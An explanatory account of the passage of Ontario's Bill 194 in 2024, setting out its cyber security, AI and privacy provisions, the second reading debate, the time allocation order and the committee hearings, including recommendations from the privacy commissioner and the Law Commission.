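# How Ontario's Bill 194 became law: from introduction to royal assent, May to November 2024

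## What Bill 194 proposed and how a bill passes in Ontario

Bill 194, formally the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024, covers cyber security, artificial intelligence and privacy in public bodies in the Canadian province of Ontario. Todd McCarthy, the minister of public and business service delivery in Premier Doug Ford's Progressive Conservative government, introduced it on 13 May 2024, and it received royal assent on 25 November. Schedule 1 created a new statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA). Schedule 2 amended the existing Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), which governs how ministries and other provincial institutions, such as hospitals and universities, handle records and personal information.

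The bill was before the legislature for a little over six months, but members debated it on one day in May and did not return to it until late October. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2024) gives these dates in its status record:

| Date in 2024 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | First reading | The House accepted the bill and ordered it for second reading |
| 28 May | Second reading | Debate opened |
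| 22 and 23 October | Second reading | Debate continued |
| 29 October | Second reading | The House limited the time for the remaining stages, passed second reading and sent the bill to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy |
| 14 and 15 November | Committee | Public hearings |
| 21 November | Committee | Clause-by-clause consideration |
| 25 November | Report, third reading and royal assent | The House adopted the committee's report and passed the bill, which received royal assent the same day |

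### The stages of a bill

A bill in Ontario has to pass only one chamber. At first reading, a minister presents the bill and members vote on whether to receive it, normally without debate. At second reading, members debate whether the province should have such a law at all, and then vote. If the bill passes, it usually goes to a standing committee, a small group of members who can examine it in detail. AMCTO, the association of Ontario's municipal managers, clerks and treasurers, pointed its members to this stage in its *Advocacy Update* because the public can then make presentations and send in written submissions.

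After the hearings, the committee considers the bill clause by clause, voting on each section and each proposed amendment. It then reports the bill to the House, which votes on the final text at third reading. Once second reading debate has begun, the House may pass a time allocation order, which sets how long each remaining stage can take.

Royal assent, the Crown's formal approval, turns a bill into a statute. The Administrator, who stands in for the Lieutenant Governor, gave Bill 194 royal assent at 4:32 p.m. on 25 November, according to the Ontario Gazette (2024). The bill became chapter 24 of that year's statutes.

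Royal assent does not always put a law into force. Most of Bill 194 required proclamation, so cabinet chose the starting date. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) set 29 January 2025 as the date for the first sixteen sections of EDSTA.

### Statutes, regulations and directives

A statute is a law that the legislature has passed. A regulation is also binding, but cabinet or a minister makes it under a power granted by a statute, and members of the legislature do not debate it or vote on it. The government can therefore change a regulation more quickly, without taking a new bill through three readings. The main dispute during Bill 194's passage was whether that speed justified leaving so much of the bill to regulation.

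EDSTA relied on two kinds of regulations. The Lieutenant Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet, could make regulations on cyber security, AI and children's data. The minister, acting alone, could make regulations setting technical standards in the same fields. The minister could also issue binding directives to public bodies on cyber security and on digital technology for people under 18. The part of Ontario's Legislation Act that governs regulations does not apply to directives, and the bill did not require the minister to publish them.

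Regulations can take effect long after the statute they fall under is passed. The Government of Ontario's online guide, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, gives 1 July 2026, about nineteen months after royal assent, as the starting date for new regulations on cyber security and on school boards' handling of children's data.

### Schedule 1: cyber security, AI and children's data

The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) is a reprint that marks the committee's changes and still shows the wording McCarthy introduced. EDSTA was to apply to "public sector entities", which included every institution under FIPPA and the Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (MFIPPA), as well as school boards and children's aid societies, which are responsible for child protection. The term also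 covered the Legislative Assembly until the committee removed it.

Cabinet could require the bodies it named to set up cyber security programs and to report incidents to the minister or another specified person. A regulation could require a program to assign responsibilities to particular people, track progress, educate staff, plan for response and recovery, and provide for oversight. The law firm Gowling WLG noted in *Ontario introduces Bill 194* that the bill did not define "incidents relating to cyber security". The firm expected the threshold for reporting them to be lower than the one for privacy breaches.

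The bill defines "artificial intelligence system" broadly, as any machine-based system that has stated or implied objectives and "infers from the input it receives in order to generate outputs". Those outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Cabinet could add other systems by regulation. A public body "uses" AI under the bill if it builds a system, buys one, has a contractor develop one or opens a publicly available tool, so an employee's use of a public chatbot for work could well count.

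Section 5 then sets out what look like firm duties. A public body must:

- inform the public about its use of AI;
- develop and implement an accountability framework;
- take steps to manage the risks;
- follow any requirements in the regulations, and avoid any use that they prohibit.

Section 6 also requires an individual to supervise the use of the system and provide information about it. But both sections bind only "prescribed" bodies in "prescribed" circumstances, meaning those that cabinet has named in a regulation. Until a regulation existed, neither section imposed duties on any hospital or ministry. Cabinet would also decide what information a body had to give the public, what it could leave out, and when it was exempt.

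The bill allowed cabinet to impose rules on the use of AI but did not impose them itself. Gowling WLG's summary nonetheless presents human oversight as something that every body using AI would have to arrange. McCarthy, opening the second reading debate, told the House that the measures would require public sector organizations to inform people whenever they were interacting with AI, and that decisions made by AI must always have a human channel, as the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2024) records in Hansard, its official transcript. The government more accurately described "laying groundwork" for responsible AI in its news release on the day of introduction, which a government member reposted as Ernie Hardeman MPP's *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online* (2024).

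The provisions on minors followed the same design but applied only to school boards and children's aid societies. Cabinet could set rules for how the boards and societies it named collected, used, kept and disclosed specified digital information about people under 18. It could also require reports on those practices or forbid them. The minister could set technical standards for digital technology that these bodies made available to minors, presumably including classroom software.

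The only obligation in Schedule 1 that needed no regulation was the duty to comply with a ministerial directive, and that duty required nothing until the minister issued a directive. Under the general clauses, a failure to comply would not invalidate any decision, and EDSTA would not create a private law duty of care, which a negligence claim requires. If EDSTA conflicted with another statute or regulation, the other would prevail. The schedule contains no penalty and gives no role to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), then Patricia Kosseim, the independent officer of the legislature who oversees the province's privacy laws.

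### Schedule 2: privacy duties and the commissioner's powers

Schedule 2, by contrast, placed most of its duties directly on institutions. The committee did not amend this schedule, so its wording in the enacted text, the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), is the same as when McCarthy introduced it.

Before an institution collected personal information, its head would have to ensure that a written privacy impact assessment was prepared. The assessment would have to explain why the institution needed the information and what legal authority it had to collect it. It would also have to identify the types and sources of information, the job titles of those with access, any limits on use, and the retention period. It would have to describe the safeguards, the risks to individuals if those safeguards failed, and the steps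 the institution would take to prevent a breach or reduce its effects. The institution would have to carry out those steps before collection or, if that was impossible, within a reasonable time afterwards. It would have to update the assessment if it significantly changed the purpose for which it used the information. Institutions would have to give the IPC an assessment on request, but would not have to file assessments routinely. Regulations could add to the required contents or exempt institutions from preparing an assessment.

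The schedule also introduced mandatory breach notification. An institution would have to report a theft, loss or unauthorized use or disclosure of personal information to the IPC, and notify the person concerned, if it was reasonable to believe there was a "real risk" of significant harm. (Gowling WLG misstates the test as "reasonable risk".) Significant harm includes identity theft, financial loss, humiliation and damage to relationships. In judging the risk, an institution would have to consider the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of misuse, what the individual could do to limit the harm, and any guidance from the IPC. Both notices were due "as soon as feasible", with no fixed number of days. The notice to the individual would have to mention the right to complain to the IPC, ordinarily within one year.

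Such a complaint, or any other reason to suspect non-compliance, would allow the IPC to review an institution's "information practices", meaning how it collects, uses, protects and disposes of personal information. The commissioner could demand relevant records, and staff would have to co-operate. After hearing from the institution, the commissioner could order it to stop or change a practice, adopt a different one, or return, transfer or destroy information, but only as far as reasonably necessary to achieve compliance.

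The whistle-blower clause allowed anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that an institution had broken FIPPA, or was about to, to notify the IPC and ask for confidentiality. The commissioner had to protect the person's identity after promising to do so. The clause did not ban reprisals by employers.

A less prominent change let service counters such as ServiceOntario, the province's outlet for licences and health cards, keep customer information and reuse it for other services with the person's consent. McCarthy called this "tell us once". This part took effect on royal assent, while the privacy duties and the IPC's new powers required proclamation.

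As introduced, the bill would amend only one existing statute, FIPPA, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Acts affected*. It left MFIPPA unchanged, so a city government could face new cyber security and AI rules under Schedule 1 without taking on any of the privacy duties in Schedule 2.

### Where the bill came from

McCarthy traced the cyber security provisions to 2019, when the government produced what he called Ontario's first cyber security strategy. Under that strategy, the government set up an expert panel, which reported in October 2022. McCarthy said the panel saw a need for strong governance, education, communication and co-operation, and that the bill addressed all four. The connection is plausible but loose, because the bill's list of what a cyber security program may contain includes assigned responsibilities and education, which almost any program would include.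 To show urgency, he told the House that cyber incidents in Ontario had risen from more than 10,000 in 2018 to over 28,000 in 2022, and that an average attack cost an organization almost $7 million.

The AI provisions had a separate history, beginning with consultations in 2021, when the ministry formed an expert working group from industry and universities to advise on a Trustworthy AI Framework, a set of principles for the government's own use of AI. Round tables with Indigenous groups, industry, civil society and legal organizations followed. McCarthy said that the regulations would include strict adherence to this framework, but the bill does not mention it. He cited consultations on the privacy amendments with the public and experts, including the IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission.

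This is the minister's own account, and it is clearer evidence that the government consulted on the bill's subjects than that it consulted on the text. The public had until 11 June 2024 to comment on the wording, according to Gowling WLG. That was 29 days after the bill was introduced. The legislature then rose for the summer and was not due back until 21 October.

### The parties in the House

When members returned that autumn, the Progressive Conservatives held 79 of the 124 seats, enough to pass any bill without votes from other parties. The New Democratic Party (NDP), with 28, formed the official opposition. The Liberals had nine seats and the Greens two, and six members belonged to no caucus.

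A party needed twelve seats, about a tenth of the House, to be recognized. The Liberals and the Greens both fell short, so the rules treated their members as independents. Recognition affects a party's share of speaking time and its place on committees. The Standing Committee on Justice Policy, which handled Bill 194, had seven Progressive Conservatives, two New Democrats and no Liberals or Greens, according to the membership list printed with the 21 November transcript (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024).

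## The second reading debate and the positions of the parties

McCarthy opened the second reading debate on 28 May 2024 and shared the government's time with three colleagues. According to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript, he said that cyber attacks were growing more frequent and sophisticated, and that hospitals, schools and children's aid societies were especially vulnerable. He argued that the province therefore needed the power to set requirements for each sector and collect incident reports in one place, so that it could help organizations with weak defences. He expected this to save public money in the long run by making attacks rarer and less severe.

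He called protecting children the bill's core priority. He said future regulations could set age-appropriate standards for the software on school laptops and prohibit the sale of student data for predatory marketing.

His three colleagues spent much of their time on programs outside the bill. Michael Parsa, the minister of children, community and social services, linked Bill 194 to Bill 188, a child welfare bill that would restrict access to the records of people who had been in care. Stephen Lecce, the education minister, linked Bill 194 to the government's new limits on cellphones and social media in schools. Nolan Quinn, parliamentary assistant to the health minister, described digital health projects, including a program to give more than 150 primary care providers AI "scribes" that write notes of appointments. Quinn said Ontario's health privacy law, which Bill 194 left unchanged, would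 protect the patients' information.

### What the government promised about AI

McCarthy's promises of disclosure and a human channel for AI decisions went well beyond the bill's text, even if cabinet made the regulations on which both duties depended. Section 5 required a public body to inform the public about its use of AI, which it might have been able to do with a notice on its website. The section did not itself require the body to tell people during an exchange that a machine was answering them.

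Section 6 required an individual to supervise the use of an AI system, but it gave people no right to have a person reconsider a decision. If a system wrongly refused someone a service, the refusal would stand even if the public body had neglected its duty to supervise.

Dawn Gallagher Murphy, a Progressive Conservative whose motion on the ethical use of AI in government had passed unanimously that May, went further on 22 October, telling the House that the government was establishing "foundational rights" for individuals, with the details to come in regulations. She said people would be able to get an explanation when AI affected a decision, opt out of automated services, and challenge decisions made by AI. But sections 5 and 6 placed duties on public bodies and gave individuals none of these rights. She was describing what the government hoped to do with its new powers, and a later cabinet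 could choose to do less.

### The summer recess

Only a few minutes remained for questions on 28 May, and Chris Glover, the NDP's critic for technology and innovation, asked two. He argued that hackers look for underfunded agencies, and asked whether the government would admit that the way it funded schools, hospitals and universities was putting their data at risk. McCarthy replied that the government had made the investments and was building trust, but gave no figures. Glover then asked how the government could claim to protect children online when Premier Ford had dismissed as nonsense a lawsuit by school boards against social media companies. McCarthy said that the government preferred co-operation to litigation.

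The debate adjourned before any opposition member made a speech. Glover gave the NDP's opening speech 147 days later, on 22 October. His colleague Chandra Pasma complained that the legislature had been shut for 19 weeks.

Glover said that a committee of several parties normally hears from the public after members have debated a bill. This time, he said, the government had given its own speech and "held consultations all summer long, by themselves". He argued that this broke the principle of transparency in the bill's preamble, and the next day he called the consultations secret.

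That word overstates the case, because the public could comment until 11 June, the Ontario Public School Boards' Association had written to McCarthy that month, and members on both days quoted submissions from the Information and Privacy Commissioner and the Law Commission of Ontario. But Glover was right that opposition members had had no chance to question witnesses in public, and none of the government members who spoke in October named the people the ministry had met over the summer.

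Members also disagreed about the commissioner's role in preparing the bill. Lise Vaugeois of the NDP said the commissioner became involved only after the government had written it, whereas McCarthy had listed the commissioner's office among those consulted. Both statements could be true if the ministry consulted the commissioner without showing her the text.

### Regulation or statute

Glover spoke for an hour on 22 October. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript shows that he spent about fifty minutes of it on the history of AI, its uses and risks, and the privatization of public services. When he turned to the bill, he complained mainly that it contained little. He had counted the word "regulation" 52 times in it, and concluded that ministers would decide almost everything in private.

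A word count is a crude measure, but the structure of the statute supports him. The *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (Government of Ontario, 2024) has three sections on cyber security, all of which are powers to make regulations or issue directives. Of its four sections on AI, two are powers to make regulations, and the other two have no effect without regulations. Tom Rakocevic, another New Democrat, extended the criticism to Schedule 2 when he said that none of its sections had real substance, but he was wrong, because that schedule put privacy duties directly on institutions.

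The phrase "behind closed doors" also describes the minister's directives better than it describes regulations, which the government has to publish. Pasma, quoting the commissioner, objected that the bill did not require the minister to publish directives.

Dave Smith, a Progressive Conservative who had worked in information technology, gave the government's main reply. He said that changing a statute takes eight hours of debate at second reading, a couple of days in committee and another six and a half hours of debate, or at least a week in all. He asked whether it was prudent to stay exposed for that long if an attack had compromised a public system and the rules needed to change. Will Bouma, also on the government side, later said that changing legislation could take months or even years, and that government had to move at the speed of the next virus.

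Glover conceded that regulation "would actually make sense" in Smith's example. But he wanted the statute itself to define AI and set out which uses were appropriate and which were not, as the European Union had done.

The bill already defined AI. McCarthy had read the definition aloud on 28 May while answering two government members, in the same round of questions in which Glover spoke. Glover once asked for a "robust" definition, so he may have wanted a different one, but he did not say what was wrong with the bill's. His other request was better founded, because the bill let cabinet prohibit uses of AI but did not itself prohibit any.

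Smith put his question again on 23 October, to France Gélinas, the NDP member for Nickel Belt. She answered that a bill could require every institution to have a security plan and leave the method to regulation. She objected more broadly to the phrase "regulations may be made", which she wanted changed to "will be made". That would have obliged cabinet to make regulations but would not have settled what they contained. She acknowledged this, saying it would be better still to put the requirements in the law.

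Gélinas had the stronger argument. Smith's emergency is a poor example of what regulations are for, because a new rule does not restore a hospital's computers in the middle of an attack. Speed matters more for technical standards, which go out of date quickly. But the legislature could still have required a security plan or banned a harmful use of AI itself, since neither rule would need weekly revision. Pasma added that the government would find it easier to amend laws quickly if it had not closed the legislature for 19 weeks. The government's cyber security regulations did not take effect until July 2026.

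### Europe, private companies and employees

Rakocevic spoke late on 22 October and relied heavily on the privacy consultant John Wunderlich, whose comments he read into the record. Wunderlich compared the bill's roughly 17 pages of English text with the EU's AI Act, which ran to 458 pages after four years of discussion. He summed up Ontario's approach as a request to trust the government and pass the bill.

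The page counts exaggerate the difference, because the EU law also regulates private companies that make and sell AI, while Bill 194 dealt only with public bodies. Still, the comparison supports Glover's point that a legislature can write limits on AI into a statute and take the time to debate them.

Rakocevic was mainly concerned about whom the bill left out. Phone companies and energy suppliers hold a great deal of personal data, he said, and public bodies without their own experts would hire private firms, some of them foreign, to handle their security. He also argued that workers in Ontario had less privacy protection than those in other provinces. According to Wunderlich, the province had removed protections for public employees in 1995, and federal privacy law did not cover most private-sector employees in Ontario because employment is a provincial matter. Wunderlich wanted the government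 to at least amend Bill 194 to protect public employees.

Nina Tangri, the associate minister of small business, said in her speech that the bill would help small businesses defend themselves. Rakocevic asked her why it contained no protections for the private sector. Tangri called the bill "the correct beginning" and said that more stakeholders would come forward in committee. She did not say whether a private-sector bill would follow. The bill gave small businesses no tools or resources, so any benefit to them would have been indirect.

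### Who would pay

Every opposition party asked how public bodies would afford the new requirements. Glover cited the November 2021 breach of COVaxON, the province's COVID-19 vaccination database. The government notified 360,000 people about a year later, and the health ministry's work to secure its data cost $22 million in 2023–24 alone. Glover asked how a small hospital or school board would cope if one ministry needed that much.

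He proposed that the province choose and buy cyber security software for the whole public sector. School boards would no longer each have to hire staff to find the best system, and the government could negotiate a lower price. It could also buy from Ontario start-ups, which could then cite the government contract as a credential when looking for customers abroad. He did not estimate the cost.

Pasma concentrated on schools. She said hackers had accessed the data of 70,000 current and former students in one attack on the Waterloo Region District School Board. School boards had been asking for help with cyber security before the government introduced the bill, and she read out requests from trustees, business officials and a union. Lecce had told the House in May that school boards endorsed the legislation. The school boards' association was more guarded in a letter that Pasma quoted. It was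 "extremely supportive" of stronger protection for students but wanted the province to pay in full for any new requirements.

Gélinas made the same argument for hospitals. She said that all 142 of Ontario's hospital corporations were in deficit, and that the fifty or so small hospitals in northern and rural areas had no one who could design a security system, so each would have to pay a private company for much the same work. She asked the government to provide templates and suggested that hospitals using the same electronic records could share one system.

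Brian Riddell, McCarthy's parliamentary assistant, took most of these questions on 22 October. He told Gélinas, "Yes, it will cost," but said the protection would be there. When Pasma asked who would pay, Riddell asked what it would cost if something happened to a hospital or a school. He gave another New Democrat, Teresa Armstrong, much the same answer.

McCarthy had put the average cost of an attack at almost $7 million, and Riddell had a point that prevention may well be cheaper. But a hospital cannot pay a security firm this year with money it might save by avoiding an attack later. Pasma replied that the province was already failing to do many essential things, such as carrying out safety plans for children with disabilities. Riddell also suggested that the bill could stop suicides caused by cyberbullying, though nothing in it dealt with bullying.

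Caroline Mulroney, the president of the Treasury Board, gave a fuller answer on 23 October. She said the government could collect successful projects and share them so that each hospital did not have to make its own investment. Her example was Humber River Health, a Toronto hospital that used AI to manage patient flow and had gained the equivalent of 35 beds in 11 months. This was closer to what Glover and Gélinas wanted, but the project was about efficiency rather than security, and by Mulroney's account the hospital had paid for it. No government speaker promised new money to the bodies that would have to comply.

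### The Greens

Aislinn Clancy, the member for Kitchener Centre and a school social worker, gave the only Green speech. She thanked the government for a step in the right direction and accepted that a single law could not set identical rules for every institution. She said one medium-sized medical institution had recently spent $8 million and hired three people to deal with these problems. She also said the government too often brought "red tape" without the scissors, meaning rules without the money to carry them out.

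Her main demand was that the statute itself protect human rights. She said that some tools for scoring patients' health risks adjusted their results by race, and that AI had also shown racial bias in education and policing. Developers train AI on existing material, much of it from social media companies whose platforms, in her view, carried racist and misogynistic content. She argued that public bodies therefore needed a way to vet these tools before using them.

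McCarthy and Mulroney did not dispute that AI could be biased. McCarthy had mentioned the potential for bias in May, and Mulroney called it a risk on 23 October. Both relied on human oversight and the Trustworthy AI Framework to address it, and neither offered to write human rights into the statute.

Clancy also asked the government to accept amendments in committee, where, in her experience, it accepted too few. Rick Byers, a government member, suggested in a question that the bill deserved support because it followed the privacy commissioner's recommendations. Clancy replied that the government should also seek out missing views, particularly those of the schools and hospitals that would have to apply the rules.

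### The Liberals

Stephanie Bowman, the member for Don Valley West, made the Liberal case on 23 October, and her colleague Lucille Collard supported it with questions, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript. Bowman began by calling Ontario a "laggard" and cited Quebec's work under the 2018 Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and a 2021 British Columbia privacy law. The declaration is a set of ethical principles and the British Columbia law dealt with data protection, so neither example shows that another province already had a statute like EDSTA.

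She had better evidence of delay in Ontario itself. She said that libraries and school boards, including those in Toronto and Ottawa, had asked for cyber security funding for years and that the government had repeatedly refused. She put the cost of a ransomware attack on five hospitals in southwestern Ontario at more than $7.5 million. Her estimate that compliance would cost billions was much less well supported. She based it on the $14.4 billion she said the province spent each year on all health information systems, which is a poor guide to the cost of meeting rules that did not yet exist.

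In her most distinctive argument, Bowman cited an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault to say that cabinet was a political body without expertise in cyber security, and that specialized regulators who already knew the systems should make operational decisions. McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario Bill 194* (2024), a blog post from August, also notes that most of the legislation depended on regulations the government had yet to release. While New Democrats mostly wanted the legislature to decide more, Bowman wanted independent experts to oversee the minister's decisions. Schedule 1 provided for no such oversight. Mulroney later argued that central control would end a fragmented approach to AI, but this did not address the lack of independent oversight.

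She also passed on recommendations from the Ontario Human Rights Commission, which wanted the preamble to recognize human rights and the regulations to require public bodies to be able to explain an AI system before using it. She said AI used in diagnosis was less reliable for groups poorly represented in the data, and gave heart disease in women as an example. The province's children's aid societies had told her they welcomed the bill but hoped the regulations would respect Indigenous communities' control over their own data.

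Laura Smith, a government member, pointed to the bill's protection for whistle-blowers, which covered only their identity. Bowman agreed with the aim but said that people who reported wrongdoing should not risk losing their jobs.

Collard called the bill a "show of intentions" and pressed Mulroney, in French, on how school boards could meet new obligations without harming education. Mulroney replied with the Humber River example and said some school boards were probably innovating too, though she did not know of any.

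### How the parties said they would vote

Government members tried several times to get the opposition parties to commit to supporting the bill. When Bouma asked whether the NDP would support it at second reading, Glover said he thought the party could if the government was open to major amendments and moved more of the substance into the statute. Pasma went further and thought the party could support the bill "to get it to committee". Rakocevic found much in it to support but told Bouma to "stay tuned". When Riddell asked Bowman why she was saying no, she replied that she had not said no. Clancy did not say how the Greens would vote.

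The debate stopped on 23 October while Catherine Fife of the NDP was answering questions about her speech. Second reading had reached six and a half hours, when the rules require an adjournment unless the government House leader directs the debate to continue. The House leader, Steve Clark, let it adjourn.

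## The time allocation order and the committee hearings

On 28 October, five days after the second reading debate stopped, Steve Clark moved a time allocation motion covering Bill 194 and a second bill, Bill 197, which amended the Highway Traffic Act. Members debated the motion for part of that afternoon and deferred the vote to the next morning, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Votes and Proceedings* (2024). The motion ended second reading debate on both bills, sent each to a committee and set a deadline for every remaining stage.

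Clark moved a motion on three more bills the following week, and Global News' *Ford government set to limit debate, public hearings on bike lanes law* reports that he blamed the shortened fall sitting. The Trillium's *PCs move to curtail debate and public hearings on bike lane removal* calls the two motions identical, so he presumably had the same reason for the first. This is not a strong reason, because the sitting was short largely because the House did not return until 21 October, and a majority government could have recalled it sooner.

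The time allocation order cut less from second reading than from the later stages. Members had already debated Bill 194 for six and a half hours at second reading, but third reading would get less than one hour.

The time allocation motion carried by 62 votes to 38 on 29 October, and every NDP, Liberal and Green member who voted opposed it, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's division list. The government called Bill 194 that afternoon. The order barred further debate, and the House passed second reading without a recorded division, so there is no roll call on the bill's principle. The vote on the motion is a poor guide to members' views on the bill, because some who opposed the motion may have been willing to send the bill to committee. Pasma, for example, had thought the NDP could support the bill to get it to committee, but voted against the order that sent it there.

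### Room for 33 witnesses

The order gave the minister an hour on the morning of 14 November and set aside eleven more hours for the public over two days. The clerk was to schedule three witnesses an hour, for a maximum of 33. (Bill 197 got four hours, enough for 12 witnesses.) Each witness had seven minutes to speak. Government members and the NDP each had 15 of the remaining 39 minutes in the hour for questions, and an independent member had nine.

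Anyone who wanted to appear had to apply by 6 November, eight days after the vote. Written submissions closed at 6 p.m. on Friday 15 November, and amendments were due by 5 p.m. the following Tuesday, which left parties a weekend and two working days to draft amendments based on the last submissions.

| Date | Hours available | Hours used | Most witnesses possible | Witnesses heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
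| 14 November | 5 | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 15 November | 6 | 2 | 18 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 33 | 19 |

On the first day, the representative of a fifteenth witness, the cyber security association ISC2, could not get their microphone to work. On the second day, the committee adjourned at 11:41 a.m. and left the afternoon unused. The cap of 33 therefore excluded nobody, though the short time to apply may have kept some people out.

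No hospital, school board or children's aid society testified, even though McCarthy told the committee that the first phase of the new rules would focus on them. André Côté of the Dais, a policy think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, said he had seen little of the public bodies that would have to comply. No Liberal or Green member asked a question on either day. The committee had no independent member, and the nine minutes an hour set aside for independents went unused.

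### The minister's hour

McCarthy opened by saying that the House had concluded second reading debate on 22 October. Hansard shows that it continued on 23 October.

He listed recent attacks on the Toronto Public Library, the Toronto Zoo, the city of Hamilton and five hospitals. He also named some of the groups he had met in recent months, which no government speaker had done in October. They were mostly business and technology groups, and included boards of trade and chambers of commerce in five cities, the start-up organization Communitech and the Vector Institute, an AI research body (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). He described the meetings as a chance to share highlights of the bill and gather feedback for the regulations.

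Glover repeated his complaint about the summer consultations. McCarthy answered with a history of the ministry's work since before first reading, which took up much of Glover's first seven and a half minutes. Glover then asked whether the minister would accept an amendment on human rights. McCarthy replied that the bill built on the Trustworthy AI Framework and on advice from the Ontario Human Rights Commission. When Glover asked again, McCarthy said, "the bill speaks for itself."

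Glover also returned to the underfunding of public bodies. Brian Riddell objected that the committee was there to discuss the bill, not funding, and the chair, Lorne Coe, told Glover to reframe the question. Coe upheld similar objections several more times over the two days. The ruling had some basis because the bill provided no money, but whether a small hospital could afford to comply was surely a question about the bill. McCarthy eventually answered that he expected no immediate financial impact and significant savings from avoided attacks.

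Government members mostly invited McCarthy to describe the bill's benefits. In one answer, he said that the ministry would post proposed regulations on the province's public regulatory registry, which partly addressed the complaint about rules being made in private. He added that the legislation provided for the Information and Privacy Commissioner to oversee how the regulations were carried out.

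Patricia Kosseim, the commissioner, testified next. She told Kristyn Wong-Tam of the NDP that Schedule 1 "makes no reference to my office at all," which matches the text of the bill.

### What the privacy commissioner asked for

Kosseim also settled the argument in the House over when the government had consulted her. She said the ministry had consulted her significantly while developing the bill, in a "very collaborative, open process". But the ministry had not adopted many of her recommendations, and had explained why only in some cases, such as when it thought a proposal fell outside the bill's scope.

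Her 37-page written submission contained 28 recommendations, with draft wording for the amendments. She made six requests to the committee orally.

Three concerned Schedule 1. Kosseim wanted an independent body to oversee public institutions' use of AI where it affected privacy, and pointed to Quebec's privacy law, bills in Alberta and Ottawa, and a white paper that Ontario itself had published in 2021. She wanted the statute to require that AI be valid and reliable, safe, privacy-protective, transparent, accountable and "human rights-affirming", and to ban some uses outright. She took her examples of bans from the EU's AI Act:

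- subliminal manipulation likely to cause harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile.

Third, she asked for the bill to connect the new rules on children's data with her existing powers. She already issued orders and guidance on how school boards handled personal information, and a regulation under EDSTA could contradict them.

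The other three concerned privacy law. She wanted Schedule 2 to treat children's personal information as sensitive, which would require institutions to protect it more strongly. She also wanted institutions to collect, use and disclose only the personal information they needed, a rule already in Ontario's health and child services laws. Finally, she wanted people to be able to complain to her about more than breaches.

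Under the new complaint provision, only a person whom an institution had notified of a breach could complain. Kosseim called it "one of the most narrow clauses that I have seen." Someone who learned of a breach from the news or objected to what an institution was collecting could not use it. An institution's failure to send the notice would also have prevented the victim from complaining. When Riddell asked Kosseim for her top priorities, she named this limit on complaints and the oversight of AI.

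Kosseim's counsel, Brendan Gray, added that the written submission asked for stronger protection for whistle-blowers in Schedule 2 and a new whistle-blower clause in Schedule 1. She said many of the other recommendations would make the writing of regulations more open. She had also objected to unpublished ministerial directives, as Pasma had told the House.

Will Bouma gave the government's main reply that afternoon. He was troubled by moving oversight from an elected minister to an unelected office, and said he rejected a "large administrative state". Kosseim, who reported to the legislature, wanted someone outside the government to check whether public bodies followed the rules, much as her office already did under FIPPA, but she had not asked to write the regulations.

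### Principles in the statute

Glover asked about a dozen other witnesses whether Kosseim's list of principles belonged in the legislation, and none said no. Charles Finlay, who runs the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, a university cyber security centre, said "potentially, yes", and Tiéoulé Traoré of IBM Canada wanted to compare the wording with other countries' first.

Government members had their own standard questions, asking whether the witness supported the bill and whether the minister should be able to change the rules quickly. Most of those asked said yes to both. The two sets of answers do not conflict. Kosseim herself wanted the lasting parts written into statute and the rest left to regulations, and said she could not imagine a day when Ontarians would not want AI to be safe and accountable.

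The witnesses were more divided over whether the statute itself should ban particular uses of artificial intelligence. Prateek Sureka of Technation, a technology industry association, did not want bans in the statute yet and thought regulations could add them later. The Human Rights Commission and the Law Commission wanted them in the statute from the start.

Patricia DeGuire, the chief human rights commissioner, complained that the bill never mentioned human rights. In her written submission and testimony, she made the requests that Bowman had passed on to the House and asked the government to add policing and social assistance to the areas it would deal with first. She described a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority, relying on an algorithm, wrongly investigated 20,000 families for child benefit fraud. The authorities took more than 1,000 children into care.

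Brian Saunderson, a government member, asked whether this was necessary, since Ontario's Human Rights Code already prevailed over other provincial laws. DeGuire said that leaving people to assume that protection was not enough, and that courts would look for what the legislature had written.

Susie Lindsay, counsel at the Law Commission, gave a better answer the next day. She said that places with human rights laws much like Ontario's, including the Netherlands, Denmark and Australia, had still ended up with discriminatory government systems. Such laws also work through claims brought by people who have already been harmed. The Code's primacy determines which law prevails in a dispute, but it does not require a hospital to test its software before using it. Alfred Fung of the Human Rights Commission had given an example from Britain's National Health Service, where an algorithm for ranking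 liver patients in effect excluded people under 45 without its administrators realizing it.

### The Law Commission's ten recommendations

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) sent Lindsay and its executive director, Nye Thomas, on 15 November. Its written submission made ten recommendations (Law Commission of Ontario, *LCO Appears Before Bill 194 Standing Committee*). Lindsay said seven would amend the bill's wording and the other three were promises the province could make to the public. She and Thomas presented only some of the recommendations orally (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024).

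They wanted the government to put the principles of its own Trustworthy AI Framework into the legislation and apply the law to every public body that used AI, with duties that depended on risk. Lindsay thought there could be four risk categories, as in the EU, or perhaps five, but rejected a simple split between high impact and everything else as too blunt. A low-risk tool might need no special rules, while a public body using a high-risk one would have to monitor and test it, train staff, check data quality, correct for bias and submit to independent audits.

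The LCO also proposed creating a public registry of all government AI systems and notifying people when AI had made a decision about them. The notification proposal would have put into law something close to what McCarthy had promised in May.

Law360 Canada's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says* reports a further request that the bill's objectives cover human rights and procedural fairness as well as privacy. Procedural fairness matters because a person can hardly contest a public body's decision without knowing how the body reached it.

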